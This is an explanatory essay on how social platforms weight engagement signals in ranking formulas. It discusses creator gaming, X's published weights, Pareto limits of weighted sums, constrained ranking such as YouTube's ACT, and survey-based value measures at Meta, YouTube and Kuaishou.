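| How the platform ranks | Quality | Gaming | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
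| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| By engagement, gaming is free (γ = 0) | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, gaming costs half as much as quality (γ = 0.5) | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |

When gaming takes no effort, creators ranked by engagement add it until the user is about to leave. To add more, they first have to improve the item, so the best items also contain the most gaming, and the user gets no net benefit from them. Under random ranking, creators have no reason to game. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is worse for users than random ranking whenever users are all alike and would get some benefit from an item made with no effort. If users differ in how much gaming they tolerate, either ranking can be better for them.

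A platform that only wants engagement may get more of it by ranking by quality instead. When users' tolerance varies widely, ranking by engagement leads each creator to aim at a small group and invest little in quality, which can lower total engagement.

More surprisingly, when gaming takes more effort, the quality of what people see falls, from 0.67 to 0.14 in the table, because creators put effort into gaming that they would otherwise have put into quality. Immorlica and colleagues take this as an argument for publishing ranking formulas, since creators then don't have to work out how to game them. Narayanan had warned in his 2023 piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute that people could use such information to game the rankings.

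The last column of the table slightly supports Narayanan's position. Free gaming improves quality, but the extra gaming lowers the user's utility by more than the better quality raises it, so utility is 0 instead of 0.08. In this example, the argument for transparency works only if quality matters for its own sake. There are other reasons to publish weights, and real creators may learn them even if they aren't published.

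Immorlica and colleagues also looked for the link between quality and gaming in survey answers from 1,730 people about tweets in their feeds. They used the author's apparent anger to measure gaming and the number of likes to measure quality. The rank correlation was 0.13 in Twitter's engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This supports the link only weakly, because the data would look the same if anger attracted likes but angry tweets were no better than others.

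Competition between creators can also serve users well, according to *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (2023), when creators' rewards match the value users get from the items and each user has enough items to choose from. If rewards don't match that value, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad.

Rewarding better items isn't always enough. *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (2023) shows that under a broad class of merit-based rewards, users lose a constant fraction of their welfare in natural cases, because creators crowd into whatever the majority likes and neglect niche tastes. The paper proposes reducing the total reward for serving a group once competition there starts to do harm. Google researchers Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz recommend mechanism design for problems like this. This branch of economics designs rules under which self-interested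 people produce a good result.

Creators' responses also complicate the advice to avoid noise. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2025) studies how strongly a platform should shrink its estimates of users' tastes, which reduces noise but adds systematic error. It finds that when creators adapt, the platform should generally shrink its estimates less and accept more noise. A plausible reason is that creators make what the platform estimates people like, so its systematic errors carry over into their content. The proof covers users who prefer popular content; for users with niche tastes, the best amount of shrinking is small whether or not creators adapt. Experiments with film ratings and Amazon reviews gave the same result, but they used simulated creators.

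### A test on Facebook links

Milli and colleagues tested their formula on a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook. The dataset includes how many views and how many of each of six reactions (the like and five emoji) each link received, broken down by users' age, gender and politics. Facebook had added random noise to these counts to protect privacy. They used only the links from 2017 that had at least 100,000 views in a month, which accounted for 90% of views.

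The data contain no direct measure of value, so Milli and colleagues assumed that a "love" reaction meant the user valued the link. They measured the faithfulness of every other reaction by its correlation with "love". They compared three sets of weights.

| Weights | How they were set | Most weight on |
|---|---|---|
| User-optimal | Faithfulness divided by variance | "Love" and "wow" |
| Faithfulness only | Proportional to faithfulness | "Love" and like |
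| Facebook's in 2017 | 1 for a like, 5 for any emoji | All five emoji equally |

The first two sets of weights were calculated from each month's data and used to rank the next month's links. The user-optimal weights produced the most user value of the three sets. The links ranked highest under these weights also included less misinformation, as judged by Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and came from sites with higher expert ratings.

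The findings on misinformation and site quality are more convincing, because the formula included neither. But user value was a weighted sum of the same six reactions, with "love" worth the most. People rarely press "love" on a good report about a famine, so a feed that maximised this measure could rank serious news lower.

Other choices make it hard to attribute the better result to the treatment of noise. In the theory, faithfulness has the same units as the predictions, but a correlation has no units. A rare reaction such as "wow" may therefore have gained a large weight just because small probabilities have small variances. Total value also depended on the number of reactions, while the scores used reactions per view, so the rankings may differ partly because of how many people had already seen each link.

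The test was also offline, so no users saw the new rankings and no publishers could adapt to them. The test is reasonable evidence that Facebook could have chosen better weights for the links it had in 2017, but it doesn't show how well those weights would have worked once publishers learned about them.

### Do creators respond to the weights?

Little public evidence shows how creators respond to particular weights. An ordinary A/B test can't measure their response, because both groups of users see items by the same creators. A platform could instead apply different weights to different creators, but creators compete for the same recommendations, so one group's gain would partly be the other's loss. Milli and colleagues suggest that platforms also listen to what creators report. When YouTube switched from views to watch time in 2012, for example, it had heard enough about creators' tactics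 to warn them that some, such as making videos shorter, might backfire.

*User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) reports on a three-week live test of changes to the recommendations at a large, unnamed short-video service. Topics that the service showed more often also got more new videos, with a correlation of 0.2 across hundreds of topics. The correlation is weak, and the cause could run the other way, since a service with more videos on a topic has more to show.

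X's release of its weights in August 2026 was a good opportunity to study how creators adapt, but so far it has mainly produced advice. Four days later, Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, passed on Business Insider's account of how to work within the system. By December, Mick, an X user who reads each code release with the help of the chatbot Claude, was posting long lists of tips. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one of these lists, tells people not to post three times in a row and not to count on bookmarks, which have a weight of zero. Such advice shows that people want to adapt, but not that their posts have changed. They may also be guessing at how the system works. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of Reddit, cites earlier research in which YouTube creators changed how they worked to suit an algorithm they did not understand.

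X's countermeasures are somewhat better evidence. According to Mick, X added labels in November for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and by December it was checking for them on the top 200 candidates for each feed. X says a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. In Milli and colleagues' terms, this makes replies harder to manipulate without lowering their weight for everyone else. Mick could not confirm that the labels already affect the ranking, because one of the switches is not in the public code. X's staff evidently think reply bait is worth fighting, but people were posting it long before August, so the labels don't show that publishing the weights made the problem worse.

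The weights have also kept changing. By Mick's reading, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, and the like weight went from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty for a "not interested" therefore fell from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79, even though its own weight grew. A creator who looked only at that weight could wrongly conclude that the penalty had become harsher relative to likes, and a researcher would struggle to tell which change had caused which effect.

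Simulations avoid these problems but are less realistic. In *CHASE* (2026), one language model ranks documents, a second repeatedly rewrites them to rank higher, and a third judges their quality. Over 20 rounds, the relationship between rank and quality changed even though the ranker stayed the same. If the same happens on real platforms, a team that measured a signal's faithfulness before launching new weights would need to measure it again afterwards.

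X's decision to prioritize posts from mutual followers, people who follow each other, may be the best natural experiment. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported the change on 13 July, a month before X published the full set of weights. Accounts with many mutual followers had much more to gain from the change than accounts with few, so researchers could compare how the two groups' posts changed during that month.

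## What one linear formula cannot express, and ranking under constraints

Some goals cannot be met with any set of weights. Even if every prediction were exact and creators never adapted, no weighted sum would rank certain items first, including some that a user would prefer. Using fixed weights also assumes that a reply or a long watch means the same thing for every user and topic. Some platforms therefore vary the weights or replace the sum with another formula. Others set minimum levels for some metrics and use software to find weights that meet them.

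### A compromise that never comes first

Suppose a user wants to watch one video before bed, ideally one that is both informative and funny. The app has three candidates and exact scores for how informative and how funny each one is.

| Video | Informative | Funny | Score, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score, weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sketch | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
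| Funny explainer | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) defines the Pareto front as the set of options that no other option dominates. All three videos are on the front, because the explainer is funnier than the lecture and more informative than the sketch.

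The explainer cannot rank first under any choice of non-negative weights. If the weights sum to 1, the explainer always scores 0.45, while the lecture's score equals the first weight and the sketch's equals the second. At least one of those weights must be 0.5 or more, so either the lecture or the sketch always scores higher than the explainer. Yet a user who needs some of both might judge a video by the lower of its scores on the two objectives, and on that measure the explainer ranks first, with 0.45 against 0 for each of the others.

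*ParetoChat* (2026) calls a point on the front "unsupported" if no weighted sum can select it. If the explainer had rated 0.55 on both aims, any weights between 0.45 and 0.55 would have picked it. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) notes that weighted sums can reach the whole front when it is convex, meaning it bulges outwards. When the front curves inwards, weighted sums find only the extremes. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) therefore considers them problematic when nobody knows the front's shape in advance, which is probably the usual situation for a feed.

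A feed shows more than one item, so the explainer can still appear. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it comes second. But if the pool contained fifty videos of each kind and the feed had 35 places, those weights would fill every place with lectures, or with sketches if the weights were reversed. Something outside the weighted sum, such as X's limit on near-duplicates, would have to add variety.

### When mixing is good enough

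An app makes many choices, so perhaps it doesn't need the explainer. If it shows the lecture on half of all evenings and the sketch on the other half, it averages 0.5 on both aims, which is higher than the explainer's 0.45. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) generalizes this argument. If a system may choose at random, weighted sums are enough to find all the Pareto-optimal ways of choosing. But the lecture and the sketch tie at equal weights, so the app needs another rule to set how often it shows each one.

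Mixing fails when people care about each occasion rather than the average. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, compare two rules for a power plant. A clean day can make up for a dirty one if the law limits the plant's pollution over a whole year, but not if the plant pays a fine for every day above the limit.

The same distinction matters for the user who judges by the weaker side. The mix scores 0.5 if that measure is applied to the average evening, but 0 if it is applied to each evening separately, because every evening lacks one of the two qualities. The explainer scores 0.45 either way. Someone who watches every night and wants a balanced week should prefer the mix, and someone who opens the app once should prefer the explainer. As Hayes and colleagues point out, the distinction disappears when the measure is a weighted sum, so a platform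 that uses one can't distinguish between these two users.

Averages across people can mislead in the same way. If half the users see only lectures and the other half only sketches, the platform's averages are still 0.5 and 0.5, but nobody gets a mix. *Ranking with Multiple Objectives* (2024), which tests its methods on data from LinkedIn's feed, prioritizes avoiding very poor relevance on any one request over raising the mean. It uses a concave function to combine relevance and ad revenue, so each further gain counts for less.

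The best next item can also depend on what the user has already seen. Suppose the app tracks a session's totals on two objectives, and the session's value is the smaller total. The next item can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If the totals so far are (5, 0), adding (0, 5) is better, because it leads to (5, 5) instead of (9, 4). If they are (3, 3), adding (4, 4) is better, because it leads to (7, 7) instead of (3, 8). Fixed scores would rank the two items the same way in both sessions, so they would give the wrong answer in at least one. The example comes from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*.

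### One weight for every user and topic

In *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied user behaviour on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. On a normalised scale, new users had a follow rate of 0.33, against 0.14 for the most active users. People tended to watch film and television clips for longer, but were more likely to like or save music, or follow its creator. A weight on watch time that suits film clips could therefore undervalue a short song that the user loves.

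He and colleagues interpret the follow rates as a sign that new users express satisfaction by following. But new users may simply follow more readily, which would make each follow weaker evidence that they valued the video. The first interpretation could justify a higher weight on follows for new users, and the second a lower one. To decide between them, the platform would have to measure the value-faithfulness of a follow separately for new and established users.

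The most direct remedy is to use different weights in different situations, as X does with its reply bonus for mutual followers and Pinterest does with its per-request weights. But the number of weights grows quickly. A platform with twenty signals, ten groups of users and ten topics would need 2,000 weights, far too many for staff to tune by hand. A published list would also be hard to use, because readers would have to know which group the platform had put them in.

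### Products and neural networks

Other formulas can reward balance directly. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Pantheon*, give a simplified example of the kind of formula that Kuaishou used for live streams:

score = (1 + P(click))^α × (1 + P(long view))^β + γ × P(effective view) + …

Staff choose α, β and γ. If we keep only the product and set both exponents to 1, each video's score is its two ratings multiplied together. The lecture and the sketch each score 2 × 1 = 2, and the explainer comes first with 1.45 × 1.45 ≈ 2.10.

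The product is harder to interpret than a sum because the value of humor depends on how informative the video is. Making a video 0.1 funnier adds 0.1 to its score if it has no information and 0.2 if its informative rating is 1, whereas in a sum it would add the same amount to both. Still, the formula fits on one line, and anyone who has the predictions can check the result.

Kuaishou then replaced such formulas with neural networks. Pantheon takes in the internal states of the prediction model, along with information about the user and the item, and produces one score. It has no list of ranking weights to publish, so Cao and colleagues measured how closely the final scores followed each prediction. They write that the signals kept exactly the same order of importance as under the old formula, but their figures show a small exception, since likes and follows changed places in both feeds they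 analysed. This kind of check also averages over users, so it can't show what drives any one person's feed.

EMER, built by He and colleagues, is a similar system for short videos. A long video uses up time in which the user could have reacted to others, and EMER corrects for this. Suppose someone has 20 seconds left, and the candidates are a 20-second video with a 0.8 chance of an interaction, a 10-second one with 0.7 and a 5-second one with 0.4. Ranking by chance alone puts the longest video first and yields 0.8 expected interactions. Dividing each chance by the watch time puts the two shorter videos first, and they yield 1.1 in 15 seconds. In A/B tests against the old formula, a version of EMER trained without this correction reduced follows by 7.9% and shares by 10.8%. With the correction, both rose slightly.

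The full EMER system increased time in the app by 1.4% in one feed and 1.2% in another, and raised a seven-day retention measure by 0.20% and 0.13%, respectively. Likes fell by 0.27% in the second feed. The gains are substantial for a mature platform, but EMER changed many things at once, including how the model compares candidates, so the tests don't show how much of the improvement came from personalisation.

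People still decided what counts as satisfaction. EMER is trained to rank a video with several kinds of positive reaction above a video with one, and a video with one above a video with none. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) treats such labels as biased and reports further gains from correcting the bias. *DrEM* (2026), which makes EMER more robust to noisy predictions, increased follows by 1.2% and comments by 1.4% in a week-long test, but retention by only 0.017%.

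### Setting floors

A platform can maximise one metric while keeping others above a minimum, instead of choosing weights. *Constrained Multi-Slot Optimization for Ranking Recommendations* (2016) described feed ranking as maximising clicks while keeping revenue above a set level.

The app can use a floor to select the explainer. If it picks the most informative video with a funny rating of at least 0.4, the floor excludes the lecture, and the explainer beats the sketch. This works because the floor applies to every choice. Platforms often apply floors to averages over many requests instead, which turns the method back into a weighted sum.

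Let A be the metric to maximise, B the metric with a floor, and F the floor. The standard approach adds a term to the objective:

A + λ × (B − F)

The number λ, called a multiplier, can't be negative. Because λ × F is the same for every ranking, it doesn't affect which ranking is best. If a and b are an item's contributions to A and B, the system can therefore sort items by

a + λ × b

So λ is a weight on b. Moor, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems*, derive the same rule for Spotify, where a is relevance. Staff now choose the floor, and software finds the weight. *Personal-Agent Mediated Recommendation with Cross-Platform User History* (2026) shows that, in its setting, the multiplier is zero if the ranking already meets the floor, and otherwise just large enough to reach the floor exactly.

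Since λ is a weight, it can't select the explainer either. If the funny rating must average at least 0.4, the best mix shows the sketch 40% of the time and the lecture 60%.

### Finding the multiplier

A simple way to find λ is to raise it whenever the metric is below its floor and lower it when the metric is above:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (F − B))

*LWGR* (2026) uses the same kind of rule for a ceiling while training a recommender.

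Suppose a video app wants to maximise watch time but give at least 30% of top places to new creators. On each request, the best video by an established creator competes for the top place with the best one by a new creator. The established creator's lead in predicted watch time is uniformly distributed between −1 and 9 minutes. The new creator's video gets a bonus of λ minutes and wins whenever the lead is smaller than λ, so new creators' share of top places is (1 + λ) / 10. The step size is 5.

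| Stage | λ, in minutes | New creators' share | Shortfall | Change to λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10% | 20 points | 5 × 0.20 = +1.0 |
| After one step | 1.0 | 20% | 10 points | 5 × 0.10 = +0.5 |
| After two steps | 1.5 | 25% | 5 points | 5 × 0.05 = +0.25 |

The shortfall halves with each step, and λ approaches 2. A step size of 20 would be too large, because the multiplier would keep alternating between 4, which gives new creators 50% of the places, and 0. *The Power of Linear Programming in Sponsored Listings Ranking* (2024) avoids choosing a step size by finding a range that must contain the multiplier and repeatedly halving that range.

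The multiplier also shows how much predicted watch time is lost as the floor rises. At λ = 2, raising the floor from 30% to 31% would reduce predicted watch time by about 0.02 minutes per request, or 2 minutes for each extra place. With a floor of 50%, λ would be 4, and the same increase would lose twice as much.

Moor and colleagues update the multiplier λ within a single playlist. Suppose a ten-track playlist needs three new artists, or 0.3 per track. With a step size of 1 in their formula, each track by a familiar artist multiplies λ by 1.35, and each track by a new artist multiplies it by about 0.50. The same song by a new artist can therefore rank high when the playlist is short of new artists and lower once it has several, which a fixed weight doesn't allow. In a large A/B test, the method increased the metrics with floors by 1.8% without lowering the company's measure of user satisfaction.

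### ACT on YouTube

A new prediction model can shift the ranking even when the weights stay the same, which can make a test of the model hard to interpret. If watch time rises while a secondary metric falls, the model may be better, or it may just have traded one for the other. *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how YouTube deals with this by automatically adjusting the weights of every version it tests so that all of them meet the same floors.

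Automated Constraint Targeting (ACT) starts from the original ranking score and adds a weighted term for each secondary metric. Setting all these weights to zero leaves the ranking unchanged, so ACT tries to stay close to it by looking for the weights with the lowest sum of squares that still meet the floors. If the weights (0, 3) and (2, 2) both pass, it chooses (2, 2), because 2² + 2² = 8 is less than 3² = 9. This choice depends on the units of each term. If engineers rescaled one term so that it needed a weight ten times as large, ACT could choose a different ranking.

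To test weights without a new experiment, YouTube shows a small share of users two randomly chosen candidates in prominent positions and records how they respond to each. Suppose one pair is a cooking video and a news clip, and the user likes only the cooking video. Weights that rank the cooking video higher get credit for one like, and other weights get none. Averaging this credit over all pairs estimates how many likes a set of weights would produce. The pairs are random because ordinary logs contain mostly videos that the current system already ranks highly.

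Six metrics with ten possible values for each weight give a million combinations to try. ACT can divide the metrics into small groups and search one group at a time while holding the other weights fixed. Three groups of two would need only 300 tests. But the published procedure goes through the groups once and checks only the current group's floors, so a later group could push an earlier metric back below its floor.

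In production, YouTube tunes one metric at a time. Chang and colleagues justify this by the low correlation between the metrics. When they reversed the order of two metrics, ACT chose the same weight for the first, which is encouraging but is only one test.

The system repeats the whole process regularly, for example daily, and exports a new formula for the live ranking and for each experiment. Chang and colleagues tested ACT against a fixed weight chosen by staff, using model changes that they knew would disturb a secondary metric.

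| Secondary metric | Change with fixed weight | Change with ACT |
|---|---|---|
| A property of the videos | −13.40% | −2.25% |
| Ranking of different formats | +0.39% | +0.03% |

ACT removed about five-sixths of the drop in the first metric, but the remaining 2.25% is nearly three times the 0.8% by which routine retraining typically moves that metric. In the second result, the metric rose with a fixed weight, which is odd because Chang and colleagues describe the change as one that lowers it. ACT brought it back to roughly where it started, as expected of a method that uses no more weight than necessary.

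Across 100 earlier A/B tests, the offline estimates for the first metric had a correlation of 0.82 with the changes YouTube later observed. That makes the estimates useful, but they could still understate every drop, which may be why some of the 13.40% remained. Chang and colleagues don't report how much meeting the floors reduced the primary metric. YouTube's separate learned ranking function also uses constraints, and *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gain in stability.

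### Choosing the floors

Someone still has to decide that new creators should get 30% of top places rather than 50%. That decision sets how much the platform gives up on its other objectives to give a new creator one more top place, just as choosing a weight of 2 or 4 would, but the trade-off is easier to overlook. A platform could make it clearer by reporting the constraint's multiplier next to the 30% floor.

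Using a metric's current level as its floor is tempting because nobody has to defend a new number, but it also protects whatever past decisions produced that level. Zuckerberg's refusal to launch a change that materially reduced MSI worked much like such a floor, and it protected a metric that rewarded insulting comments.

It can also be impossible to meet several floors at once. If 60% of places must go to news and 60% to music, and no video is both, the update rule keeps raising both multipliers without limit. Engineers can allow small breaches and penalise larger ones more heavily. In *Let the Agent Steer* (2026), the penalty grows with the square of the breach, so missing a target by 10% carries a hundred times the penalty of missing it by 1%. Designers still have to choose a weight for each penalty.

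A floor on a proxy can also fail to protect the goal. In the earlier model feed, comments reflect bait as well as value, and bait reduces welfare. Suppose the platform maximises comments but requires the top post of 100 to have an average like signal of at least 0.9, where an average post has 0. Ranking by comments alone already gives 0.93, so the multiplier on likes stays at zero. The top post's expected welfare is −0.23, which is worse than choosing at random. The floor would have to be above 1.34 for the ranking to do better than random choice, and finding that number takes the same knowledge of welfare as finding the right weight.

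## Using surveys to decide what each signal is worth

To learn about users' welfare, a platform can pick a small random sample of views and ask each viewer whether the item was worth their time. Few people answer, so engineers train a model to predict what any user would say about any item. Staff can then add the predicted answer to the score as one more signal and choose its weight.

Alternatively, engineers can fit the weights to the survey answers, choosing the weights on likes, comments and other signals that bring the weighted sum as close as possible to what people said. Staff still have to choose the survey questions, but they no longer have to decide how many likes a comment is worth.

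### Fitting weights to answers

In the earlier model feed, likes measure value plus noise, comments reflect both value and bait, and welfare is value minus half the bait. Suppose survey answers equal welfare plus random error, and engineers choose the weights that minimise the squared gaps between score and answer. With enough answers, comments get −0.5 times the weight of likes, the best ratio in that model, even though the platform never observes bait.

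Now suppose the question is "Was this interesting?" and people answer according to value alone.

| How the platform chose the weights | Weights (like, comment) | Welfare, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Likes alone, no survey | 1, 0 | 1.77 |
| Fitted to answers about welfare | 1, −0.5 | 1.92 |
| Fitted to answers about interest | 1, 0.4 | 1.52 |

The question about interest leads to a worse feed than no survey, even though everyone answered honestly.

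Individual answers are also noisy. One company told the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that its predictions typically correlate at about 0.2 with the actual answers. Randomness in the answers could explain much of why the correlation is so low. In the model feed, the fitted score could correlate at only 0.2 with individual answers and still at 0.68 with welfare. At that noise level, 5,000 answers would give an estimate of the comment weight with a standard error of about a fifth of its size. A few thousand may be enough to set a few overall weights, though predicting how one person would judge one video takes far more answers.

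### Surveys at YouTube, Meta and Kuaishou

When YouTube switched to watch time in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%. Cristos Goodrow, its vice president of engineering, wrote on YouTube's blog in 2021 that watch time wasn't enough either, because people sometimes stay up late watching random videos. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime", according to the post as quoted in OutlierKit's *YouTube Satisfaction Signals*. A model predicts how everyone else would rate the videos.

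Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing how much weight YouTube gives the predicted ratings.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses surveys to rank short videos. Every day, Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale of 1 to 5. Engineers convert the answers to yes or no and reweight them to correct for who responds. A small model then learns to predict the answer, mostly from predictions the main ranking model already makes, which lets it learn from a few thousand answers a day. The final ranking formula uses its output to modestly boost videos with high predicted interest and demote those with low.

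Meta had previously used rules of thumb to guess people's interests. Of the videos these rules marked as a match, 48.3% were a match according to the survey. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of its matches are still wrong.

Kuaishou asks some viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of those viewers respond, which works out to less than one answer per 10,000 views. In ordinary training, data on watching and liking would swamp so few answers. Li and colleagues therefore give the survey its own small set of parameters, then push the main model to rank videos that satisfied people above videos that didn't. Pushing too hard made the ranking worse in their offline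 tests.

| Test | Survey answers | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels, over 10 million users | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Kuaishou, first feed, 7 days | "Satisfied" +0.93%, "dissatisfied" −0.65% | Watch time +0.56%, retention measure +0.04% |
| Kuaishou, second feed, 7 days | "Satisfied" +0.53%, "dissatisfied" −1.13% | Watch time +0.46%, retention measure +0.04% |

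The companies reported these figures themselves. Better survey answers are the least surprising result, because each company trained its ranking to produce them. The other outcomes also improved, and they are more independent evidence. Meta also reports that retention improved, but gives no figure.

### The choice of question

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), from a second team at Meta, compared three survey questions using almost 200,000 answers from 18 countries. It tested whether the answers to each question helped predict who would come back the next day. A model based on people's recent activity was right 78% of the time. Adding their answers to "Was this video worth your time?" or to the question about interests made no significant difference, but adding how likely they said they were to return for more posts like this one raised the figure to 83%.

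This is a large improvement, but the answer may depend more on the person than on the video. Someone who opens the app every morning might answer "very likely" whatever they have just watched. Bakhshi and colleagues accounted for past activity, which reduces but does not remove this problem.

They then used the prediction in a live ranking. A video gets a fixed boost if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76, and a penalty that grows as the chance falls below 0.38. Between those thresholds the score doesn't change, so uncertain predictions do no harm. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, which was only just statistically significant, while reported content fell by about 1.4%. Evidently, the answers to a question can be very good at predicting who will return, but much less useful in ranking for getting users to return. The reverse is also possible, since answers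 to the interests question predicted little here, but Meta credits that question with improving retention on Reels.

Wording also affects the answers in other ways. According to the 2024 workshop review, people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry and whether it would make people angry. Most answers on five-point scales are 4 or 5, so "worth your time" barely separates good videos from excellent ones. YouTube has tried a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Broad questions can also give results that conflict with those from specific ones. In one test, Facebook's 2018 ranking change increased the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%, although many users said in other surveys that their feeds had got worse.

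Staff can also look for a question that supports a decision they have already made. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. A company can more easily defend demoting posts that its users disapprove of than posts that it dislikes itself.

### Who answers

People who respond to surveys may differ from those who ignore them. Suppose young and older viewers watch equally often, but only 1% of young viewers respond, compared with 4% of older viewers. If 80% of young viewers and 50% of older viewers are satisfied, 56% of respondents will be satisfied, while the true figure is 65%. Counting each young viewer's answer four times corrects the error.

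Bakhshi and colleagues make this kind of correction for age, region, time on the platform and activity. It works only if respondents resemble non-respondents of the same age and habits. If annoyed viewers are more likely to answer than contented ones but are otherwise the same, no reweighting will reveal the bias. Moods cause a similar problem. Random good and bad moods average out over many answers, but if people are grumpier late at night, the model may learn that the videos they watch then are worse.

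The timing of a survey can also exclude people. Kuaishou surveys people only after they have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it misses those who swipe away at once. Bakhshi and colleagues include viewers who skipped the video, which gives them evidence about the videos people liked least.

Another survey model targets bad experiences directly. According to *USM* (2024), after the model launched, user reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%.

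### An anchor action in place of a survey

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, infer what each signal is worth without a survey. They treat whether a user values a post as a yes-or-no variable that the platform never observes directly. The designers choose one trusted action, called the anchor, and state how likely a user who takes it is to value the post. The worth of every other action follows from how it relates to the anchor.

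Suppose users value half of all posts and press "See less often" on 1% of them. If they never press it on posts they value, they must press it on 2% of the others. When the chance of pressing depends only on value, this gives

P(not valued | action) = P(anchor | action) / P(anchor | not valued)

If people press the button on 0.1% of the posts they repost, they don't value 0.1% / 2% = 5% of those posts, so the chance that they value a post they repost is 95%. By the same calculation, the chance is 90% for posts they reply to if they press the button on 0.2% of them, and 65% for posts they click if they press it on 0.7%.

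The next table shows what happens if the designers trust the button completely but people sometimes press it on posts they value, perhaps because they want fewer interruptions.

| Presses that are really on valued posts | Inferred value of a repost | Of a reply | Of a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% | 65% |
| 30% | 68% | 66% | 56% |
| 60% | 41% | 42% | 47% |

With a moderately bad anchor, all actions seem closer in value, so a click seems worth nearly as much as a repost. Once more than half the presses are on valued posts, the order reverses, and the platform ranks posts that people click above posts that they repost. More data can't fix this, because the error is in the assumption that defines value.

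The general method needs three assumptions about the anchor. First, whatever else a user has done, the chance of pressing the button must differ between posts they value and posts they don't. Second, pressing it must not lead to any of the other actions. Third, once someone has pressed it, their earlier clicks must give no further information about whether they valued the post.

Milli, Belli and Hardt applied the method to three days of data on notifications that recommended tweets to Twitter users, with "See less often" as the anchor. Their first models wrongly treated clicks as a sign of low value. People often open a tweet before deciding that they dislike it, so a click made them more likely to press "See less often", and the models left out that effect.

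| Action | Chance of value, no link from clicking or opening to the button | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Reply | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Like | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweet | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| More than 20 seconds on the tweet | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Quote | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model can also evaluate combinations. A long stay in the app meant a 91% chance of value if the user had come from the phone's home screen, but 64% if they were already in the app. A weighted sum of separate actions can't represent this.

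Adding the link requires an estimate of how often people click on tweets they don't value. Milli, Belli and Hardt got one by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. Suppose people click on 17.5% of random notifications and 25% of chosen ones. Under those assumptions, there is a 65% chance that a user who clicks on a chosen notification values it. If users valued a fifth of the random notifications instead of none, the chance would be 75%. The method replaces many hand-set weights with a few assumptions that are also set by hand and can matter just as much.

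The values for replies and quotes look too high. People quote tweets to mock them, and someone angry enough to write a reply may not also press "See less often". Using "See less often" as the anchor would then miss the posts that caused trouble at Facebook and X. Likes would not be a safe replacement for that anchor, because people also use them to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. Milli, Belli and Hardt checked that the order of the actions was plausible, and they recommend comparing the results with surveys.

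A recent system for YouTube's short videos combines the two approaches. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, infer three hidden quantities: how much someone consumes, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative. Surveys and negative feedback establish which direction is positive. The model also estimates what to expect given the video's length, the session and the user's habits, so a like from someone who likes almost everything counts for little. The ranking score leaves out how actively people respond, because activity alone isn't evidence of enjoyment. In a 14-day test, the system raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. *Mend the Measurement Gap* doesn't define that measure, so it is hard to tell how much the measure overlaps with the feedback used in training.

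### Short-run engagement against retention

Surveys are one kind of non-engagement signal. Platforms also use quality scores, such as a model's estimate of whether a post is clickbait, and controls such as "see less like this". Few people use the controls, but their feedback can be useful. In 2022 Facebook used clicks on the "X" in the corner of posts to predict dislikes, and adding this prediction to the ranking reduced inflammatory viral content by 8–10%. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts using predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question, which reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

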